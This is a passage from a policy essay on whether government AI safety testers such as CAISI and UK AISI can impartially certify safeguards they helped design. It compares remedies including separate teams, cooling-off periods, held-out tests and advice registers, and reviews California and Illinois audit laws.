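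Suppose Chinese intelligence secretly reads all the testers' private messages and finds that they sincerely believe the safeguards work. The official no longer has to worry that they are lying, and the main remaining question is whether they are competent. If they advised on the safeguards, the official also has to ask whether they could have recognised their own mistakes. Even perfect proof of honesty doesn't remove the self-review threat, so a treaty that dealt with national loyalty would still have to deal with self-review.

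A rival's acceptance is a demanding test, and it is partly unfair because China might reject a sound certificate to gain an advantage in other negotiations, which no reform of CAISI could prevent. A more useful test may be whether a third country, such as Brazil, would find the rejection reasonable. Brazil might well side with China if the certifier had helped design the safeguard, but without that conflict of interest China would need a better reason for rejecting the certificate.

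The test also applies in reverse. China has no single specialised body for AI safety, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. It has sent representatives of its internet regulator and its economic planning commission into AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on the release of the most advanced models. If those officials suggested changes to a model's safeguards and later certified them, Washington would almost certainly object, and would then struggle to explain why Beijing should accept a certificate from CAISI.

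The United States and China are far from exchanging certificates. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included sharing best practices for testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Shared methods would help Chinese experts judge how good an American test was, but the experts couldn't confirm from the method alone that the testers had applied it impartially.

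### Allies that certify each other's models

Britain and the United States could try to solve the problem by having UK AISI certify American models and CAISI certify British ones, so that neither would be vouching for its own country's companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see UK AISI as well placed to be an honest broker because it has technical talent and wasn't created by either AI superpower.

In practice, Britain would do nearly all the certifying under the swap. American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that Delo cites.

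More importantly, a swap changes the certifier's nationality but not its past involvement. Suppose two red-teamers, Ann and Bob, both worked on a bakery's classifier. Ann lives on the same street as the baker, so the chocolate maker asks Bob to sign the certificate instead. Bob isn't the baker's neighbour, but he would still be judging a classifier he helped design.

CAISI and UK AISI face a self-review threat when they assess Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers if both did more than report faults. They may also share blind spots, because their findings reached the same engineers and shaped the same system. For example, if both agencies assumed while advising that nobody would ask for a dangerous recipe in a song, neither might test for it, and the second agency's approval would add little to the first's.

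For other safeguards, the swap might help:

| Safeguard | Tester known to have worked on it | Effect of asking the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Little, if both advised on the design |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI | CAISI could bring a fresh view, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | NNSA | British experts could bring a fresh view, if they could see the indicators |

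For OpenAI's biological safeguards, the relying party would have to choose between a British tester that had worked on them and an American tester that hadn't but came from the developer's own country. Britain has its own nuclear weapons experts who could assess the nuclear classifier, but the NNSA would have to let them examine criteria that may reflect American secrets.

A rival state might not regard Britain as independent in any case. For 17 days in the autumn, UK AISI's early access to new American models was subject to a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* said that the request made it harder for the British prime minister to present his country as an honest broker. The White House gave way, but a Chinese official would remember that it could interrupt the certifier's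 work at any time.

Testers from a third country might have neither the national loyalty nor the past involvement. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several national institutes and evaluators in the United States also use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. Testers who share this software needn't make the same mistakes, because each can still write its own attacks. But if they also borrow UK AISI's attacks, a French certificate could have the same gaps as a British one.

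## Ways to keep advice and certification apart

Asking another country's institute is only one way to find a certifier who hasn't advised the developer. Suppose the bakery hires a red-teaming firm. In March Ann, one of the firm's red-teamers, recommends a design for the chatbot's classifier, and in June the bakery wants a certificate. The firm could deal with Ann's involvement in at least seven ways, and could combine several of them.

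| Remedy | What happens in June |
|---|---|
| Separate teams | Ann's colleague Carl tests the chatbot and decides on the certificate |
| Separate bodies | Another firm does both |
| Cooling-off period | Ann, or her whole firm, may not assess the chatbot until a year after her advice |
| Partial withdrawal | Ann tests everything except the classifier |
| Held-out test | Somebody else writes attacks that neither Ann nor the bakery has seen |
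| Review by an uninvolved tester | Ann assesses the chatbot, and a tester who took no part in her work checks it before the firm signs |
| Public register | The firm publishes a record of what Ann advised and when |

Each remedy has to deal with up to four distortions in Ann's judgement. She may be reluctant to admit a mistake, wrongly remember having tested something, overlook something she also overlooked in March, or test the classifier too little because she thinks she knows it.

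### Giving the work to a colleague

If Carl takes over, Ann's false memories no longer matter. He is also less likely to skimp on testing the classifier, because he doesn't already know it. He has no mistake of his own to admit, but he may have to tell the bakery that his colleague's design was bad, and they may share a manager who approved the design.

Separate teams do the least about blind spots. Carl learned the job from the same people as Ann and may use the same collection of attacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how much this matters. They wrote it for AI systems that audit other AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If each checker misses a share *p* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

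*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 if the checkers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. If Ann and Carl each miss 30% of faults, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated and 19.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for government testers, so it could be close to 0 or close to 1.

Adding colleagues helps less than one might expect. By a related formula, *n* checkers with correlation *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five colleagues are worth about 1.7 independent checkers, and no number of colleagues is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges, from seven model families, that was worth only about two independent votes. People may differ from one another more than AI models do, but a firm that wants a fresh view should probably hire an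 outsider before adding a fifth colleague.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, offers a model for separating roles within one body. Kalkar and colleagues describe how its Research Committee and its Review Committee evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A government tester could copy this by having its certifiers answer to a committee that the head of the advisory team doesn't control. Carl and Ann would then no longer share a manager with a stake in Ann's design.

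The main drawback of separate teams is that Carl lacks some of Ann's knowledge. The firm could reduce this problem by giving him her list of successful attacks but not her opinion of the repairs. He can check the list for himself, but her opinion might persuade him not to test the classifier.

### Waiting a year

A cooling-off period does little to improve Ann's judgement. A year later she will remember her tests less accurately, and she may still hold any mistaken beliefs she had in March. The wait helps mainly because the bakery may have replaced the classifier by then. If it hasn't, or if the new classifier still uses her definition of a leak, she will be judging her own work.

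A better rule might end the exclusion when the adviser's contribution is no longer part of the safeguard. But a fixed period is easier to enforce, because people will disagree about when that has happened.

The cooling-off periods in AI proposals mostly address people moving between evaluators and developers, rather than evaluators assessing safeguards they helped build. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that evaluators wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They compare this with rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. Brundage and colleagues likewise want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

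These rules are a sensible response to a self-interest threat, since an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. But neither rule would apply to a government tester who advises a developer and certifies its classifier a few days later, because the tester never changes employer. A cooling-off period aimed at self-review would have to start when the tester gives advice.

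The rule would also have to specify who must wait. If only Ann has to wait, it has the same effect as separate teams, except that the separation eventually ends. Making her whole firm wait would have the same effect as using a separate body, at least for a year, and a firm that never stopped advising could never certify.

### Stepping back from one part

Partial withdrawal makes use of more of Ann's knowledge. She can test the bakery's monitoring and account bans, which she didn't advise on, while Carl tests the classifier. None of her four distortions affects his testing, and the firm loses very little of her time.

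However, some attacks exploit more than one part of a system. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until CAISI combined them with another type of attack. If Ann tests the monitoring and Carl tests the classifier, neither may try an attack that uses a weakness in both. Someone uninvolved would also have to test the whole system.

Ann also couldn't sign the certificate. Whether the chatbot is safe enough depends on the classifier, so she would be vouching for her own design even if Carl had tested it. Partial withdrawal doesn't help when the adviser shaped everything the certificate covers. If the NNSA withdrew from judging whatever depends on its indicators, it would have almost nothing left to judge in the nuclear classifier.

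### Using a different body

Having a separate body certify the safeguards removes more of the self-review threat than splitting advisers and testers into separate teams, because the body's testers have no mistakes of their own to admit and no colleagues to protect. It also looks better to outsiders, who can't tell whether separate teams in the same organization discuss their work informally.

A certifier from a separate organization can still share the blind spots of the tester who gave the advice. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that this group overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and the evaluators they hire. They also cite a concern in earlier research that shared networks and schools of thought could produce an ideological "monoculture". If everyone who knows how to break a classifier learned it in the same few places, using a separate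 organization does little to ensure that the certifier catches what the adviser missed.

Moving certification from CAISI to another agency might not count as separation, because both agencies answer to the same government and GAO treats entities under common control as one body. A private certifier avoids this problem but may depend on the developer for its fees.

Using separate bodies for advice and certification is expensive, because the second body needs its own specialists, access to unreleased models and, for nuclear safeguards, security clearances. The developer also has to show its list of known weaknesses to more people, any of whom could leak it.

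Having an uninvolved tester review Ann's assessment takes less work than a new assessment, because the reviewer can build on hers. How much it helps depends on what the reviewer does. Suppose Ann tried 100 attacks on the chatbot, none of them songs. A reviewer who only reads her report will find it thorough, and one who reruns her attacks will confirm her results, but neither will discover that the chatbot gives out its recipes as songs. A reviewer with two free days to invent new attacks has a reasonable chance of noticing.

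Kalkar and colleagues propose a "skilled IVO panel" (IVO stands for independent verification organisation) to review contested findings or carry out extra assessments. The panel would have taken no part in the original evaluation, and a separate fund administrator would choose and pay it. They adapted the idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require a firm it regulates to undergo an independent review at the firm's own expense.

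Reviewing contested findings is a poor way to catch leniency, though, because a developer that passes too easily won't contest the result. The same paper has a better proposal, in which the body that licenses the verifiers would check some of their assessments at random, as well as those with the highest stakes and those that have drawn credible complaints. An adviser who had been too lenient with their own classifier then couldn't rely on the assessment going unchecked.

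### Tests that nobody has seen

A held-out test limits Ann's distortions even if she runs it herself. Somebody else has already chosen the attacks, so she can't skimp on testing the classifier or rely on a false memory of having tested it. She also has less room to be lenient, because a count of successful attacks is harder to soften than an opinion. But if the person who wrote the attacks shares her blind spot, the test will miss the same problems.

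Keeping the test secret is difficult because a tester usually attacks a model that runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can record every attack. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the audited company cannot watch or influence the tests. They compare these with the environments that regulators operate to test food, medical devices and car emissions.

Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software from OpenMined that runs an evaluation on secure hardware and protects each side's material from the other, but only with small systems that weren't in production use. Until this works for the largest models, testers should probably treat each held-out test as usable once. If the developer fails, it will want to know which attacks succeeded, and the tester will need new ones for the next attempt after disclosing them.

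Held-out tests take up much of the time of the few people who can invent good attacks. These testers have to keep inventing new ones, and they can't give any of them to the developer as advice.

### A register of advice

A public register helps other people decide what Ann should be allowed to judge, though it doesn't change her own thinking. A useful entry might read: "On 14 March, Ann recommended that the classifier read the chatbot's answers. The bakery did this in version 3." Anyone choosing a certifier for version 3 would then know to avoid her, and outsiders could see whether the firm had chosen someone else.

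Such a record would have shown whether British or American testers shaped Anthropic's restructured safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also propose public registers, but theirs would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A government tester who spent a year helping to design a classifier, but had no shares or consulting fees, could appear in such a register with no conflict of interest. The register would have to include technical advice to help against self-review.

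Some advice is too sensitive to publish because it would show attackers where a safeguard was weak. The public entry could give only the date, the safeguard and the kind of help (a reported fault, a suggested repair or a set of criteria), and the certifier would receive the full text. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar division for assessment reports, in which the company and the licensing body receive the complete version and the public receives a short structured statement.

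Missing entries are another problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander follow the rule that "unknown is not independent", so an auditor can't claim full marks for not sharing AI components with a developer that won't disclose which ones it uses. A certifier could apply the same rule to advice. If a tester worked with a developer for a year and has no record of what it said, the certifier would assume that the tester had given advice.

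The register takes staff time, since someone has to write up every meeting. It might also make testers more guarded. An engineer who asks an informal question may get a worse answer if the tester knows it will be published.

### What AI auditing proposals say about advisers

Recent proposals for AI audits restrict advisers, but they were written mostly with private firms in mind. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to "maintain strict boundaries between assurance work and non-assurance work", such as consulting. They list government entities among the possible auditors, so the boundary presumably applies to a government tester that carries out an audit. It is less clear whether they would count free suggestions for repairs as consulting. The standard audit report they propose contains recommendations, so they evidently accept some advice, as the SEC does.

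Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and conclude that verifiers should not "sell remediation or advisory services to the companies they evaluate". UK AISI and CAISI don't sell anything, so on a literal reading this rule would let them both advise and certify. But free advice creates the same blind spots as paid advice, so a rule for government testers would have to restrict giving advice as well as selling it.

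Under the same paper's proposal, verifiers would also come close to advising. When a verifier finds a serious fault, it should describe the fault and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The company then makes the repair, and the verifier tests it again. Like the red-teamer who told the bakery that forty hours would be enough, the verifier may later hesitate to reject the evidence it asked for. The proposal limits this danger by having a separate body set minimum standards for evaluations, so the verifier couldn't invent a pass mark for each developer.

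Under another of its rules, the licensing body "should not conduct evaluations itself". This would prohibit the double role that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act gave CAISI.

Embedded assessments instead bring evaluators closer to developers. Outside evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as its employees have. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues want them to be continuous, with public reports at least every quarter that list any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. The evaluators would also check whether fixes keep working.

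The same people would then recommend changes and judge the results, month after month, while sitting near the engineers who made them. Charnock and colleagues recognise that long-term proximity could harm independence. They suggest that the evaluators rotate between reviews, or that colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings from time to time. Rotation helps against self-review as well as familiarity, because a newcomer has no earlier recommendations to judge. But it also loses knowledge, because each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

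They say that evaluators should, at a minimum, disclose and manage relevant conflicts, keep editorial control of their reports, and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the result. Government testers would easily meet the commercial conditions. The evaluator and the developer would decide in their agreement whether past advice is a "relevant" conflict, and both might prefer to decide that it isn't.

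The audit protocol by Ghanem and Al-Bander replaces the yes-or-no question of whether an auditor is independent with three scores from 0 to 3. The scores cover who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The lowest score becomes the grade for the whole audit, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point.

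On the scale for control, self-review scores 0 and a second team in the same organisation and reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation that the audited company pays scores 2. An auditor scores 3 if it has enforceable rights of access and a third party appoints and pays it. UK AISI fits none of these exactly, because the British government funds it but developers can refuse it access.

The protocol is ambiguous about how to score a tester that has given advice. Its step-by-step procedure gives a score of 0 to any auditor that "reviews its own work", which would include a government tester that helped design the classifier. Its scoring table describes the same score as self-review "by the agent or its operators". A government tester doesn't operate the classifier, so its past advice wouldn't count against it under that wording. Anyone adapting the protocol for government testers would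 need to use the first wording.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would reveal, assuming that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. They say they chose that number and did not measure it, so their results can't show how much separating teams helps in practice. Their warning about shared mistakes is more useful here. If the person who writes the test and the person who sets up the system both start from the same wrong specification, no inventory of software would reveal the mistake. The circular validation of the nuclear classifier carried the same risk.

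*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, an earlier paper by Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its own safety rules, from adequacy reviews, which judge whether the rules and the developer's way of applying them are good enough. An adviser could do some compliance work fairly safely because it leaves less to judge. For example, Ann can confirm that the bakery updates its classifier every week, as it promised, without judging whether her design works. The paper's list of possible reviewers includes accounting firms, law firms, consultancies and AI evaluators, but not government bodies.

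### What California and Illinois require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes as entities with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, with advice from working groups on standards and procedures.

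Kalkar and colleagues report that applicants must also demonstrate independence. The official summary of the final law doesn't mention advisory work, so the agency may have to decide whether an organisation that has advised a developer is independent of it. An early version of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules. That version covered only private entities, whereas the summary refers to "entities" without qualification.

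That change might allow a government tester to be designated, but the tester would have little reason to apply. Designation is voluntary, and the law doesn't require developers to have their models assessed. CAISI and UK AISI can keep testing models in California without being designated.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, who must register by 2029. CIO Dive describes it as including standards for "independence, transparency and integrity". The registry lists auditors rather than the advice they have given, so the bakery could learn from it that Ann's firm is a recognised auditor without learning that she designed the classifier. California could add a register of advice fairly cheaply by asking each auditor to list the developers it has advised and on what.

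Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. From 2028, SB 315 requires the largest developers to "annually retain a third party" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues) to check independently whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers (quoted in Kalkar and colleagues).

Financial independence protects against self-interest. A government tester or university laboratory that spent a year redesigning a developer's classifier without charge would still be financially independent of that developer. Unless the law's other provisions deal with advice, the law would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer but allow one who designed the safeguard.

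In practice, government testers probably won't become auditors under the law. A developer has to "retain" the auditor, which suggests hiring one, and UK AISI and CAISI aren't for hire. The audit also concerns compliance with the law, so it is closer to checking that a developer keeps its promises than to certifying that its chatbot is safe. None of the three laws requires a government tester to certify a safeguard it helped build, or clearly prohibits it from doing so.

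### When there aren't enough experts

Strict separation requires two sets of experts, and some fields barely have enough people for one. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic on the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. Rotating the evaluator would have required a second person with the same skills, and an uninvolved reviewer to check the second person's work would have been a third.

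The proposals therefore allow exceptions. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections to a leading developer would be "both impractical and undesirable", and they rely mainly on disclosing and managing conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors depart from the usual safeguards if they justify this and disclose it prominently. For example, someone who recently left a developer could work on an audit of that developer as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead the audit. The European Medicines Agency kept a similar exception for scarce specialists.

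These exceptions were written for people who have worked for developers, but could also apply to people who have advised them. Carl could lead the assessment of the bakery's chatbot and hire Ann to explain how the classifier works. She would answer his questions and try to break the parts he chose, and he would decide what the results meant and sign the certificate.

This works only if Carl can judge what Ann tells him. Brundage and colleagues worry that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results. Signing gives Carl a reason to be careful, but he may still lack the knowledge to check Ann's advice. If an NNSA specialist said that a list of nuclear indicators was complete, a lead certifier without access to the secrets behind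 it would have little choice but to accept that.

The certifier can therefore use the adviser more safely to find faults than to rule them out. If the NNSA specialist breaks the classifier, the certifier can see that it has failed. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the classifier works, so the certifier should then look for another attacker, even a less knowledgeable one.

Kalkar and colleagues add a way to check the experts themselves. Forensic laboratories test their staff's skills, and some of these tests could be hidden in routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. An institute could likewise plant faults in its ordinary assessments. If advisers missed more of these faults in a safeguard than their colleagues did, the institute could stop having them assess that safeguard.

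### An institute with 30 testers

Suppose an institute has 30 safeguard testers, 12 of whom spent last year advising one developer. Certifying one of that developer's models takes six testers three months, so a team of six can certify four models a year. An outside certifier has 12 testers. They have to learn the developer's systems first, so a team of six takes four months and can certify three models a year. (All of these numbers are invented.)

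| Arrangement | Who may certify this developer's models | Models a year if the advice has ended | Models a year if 12 testers always advise full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | All 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Partial withdrawal | All 30, but advisers skip the part they advised on | 20 | 12 |
| Separate teams | The 18 who didn't advise | 12 | 12 |
| One-year cooling-off for each adviser | The 18, then all 30 after a year | 12, then 20 | 12 if the same people always advise, 4 if a new group takes over each year |
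| One-year cooling-off for the institute | Nobody, then all 30 after a year | 0, then 20 | 0 |
| Outside certifier | The outsider's 12 testers | 6 | 6 |

The figures for partial withdrawal assume that the advised part takes a fifth of the work, which the other 18 testers can easily cover. Under every arrangement, the 12 advisers could still certify models from developers they hadn't advised.

If the institute keeps giving advice, separating the teams doesn't reduce the number of models it can certify. The 12 advisers are busy with or without a rule, so the other 18 staff still certify 12 models a year. The institute loses only the use of the advisers' knowledge in certification and the freedom to move people between teams.

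Under a cooling-off rule, rotating testers through advisory work leaves fewer of them to certify models. If a new group of 12 takes over the advisory work each year, then in any year 12 testers are advising and another 12 are waiting out their cooling-off year. The remaining six testers can certify four models. An institute with a cooling-off period should therefore keep the same people in advisory work, even though they may grow too close to the developer.

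A cooling-off period for the whole institute would make it choose between advising a developer and certifying that developer's models, because it couldn't certify any of them while it advises. An outside certifier would let the institute keep advising, with all 30 of its testers if it likes, but the certifier would need 24 testers of its own to certify 12 models a year.

Counting testers also hides the shortage of specialists. Suppose only five of the 30 know enough biology to assess safeguards against biological weapons, each assessment needs two of them, and four of the five advised the developer. Separate teams would leave 18 eligible testers but only one biologist, so the institute couldn't certify any biological safeguards. If it allowed one adviser to assist as a subcontractor, led by the uninvolved biologist, it could assess four models a year. It could assess just as many without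 this exception if it had kept a second biologist out of the advisory work.
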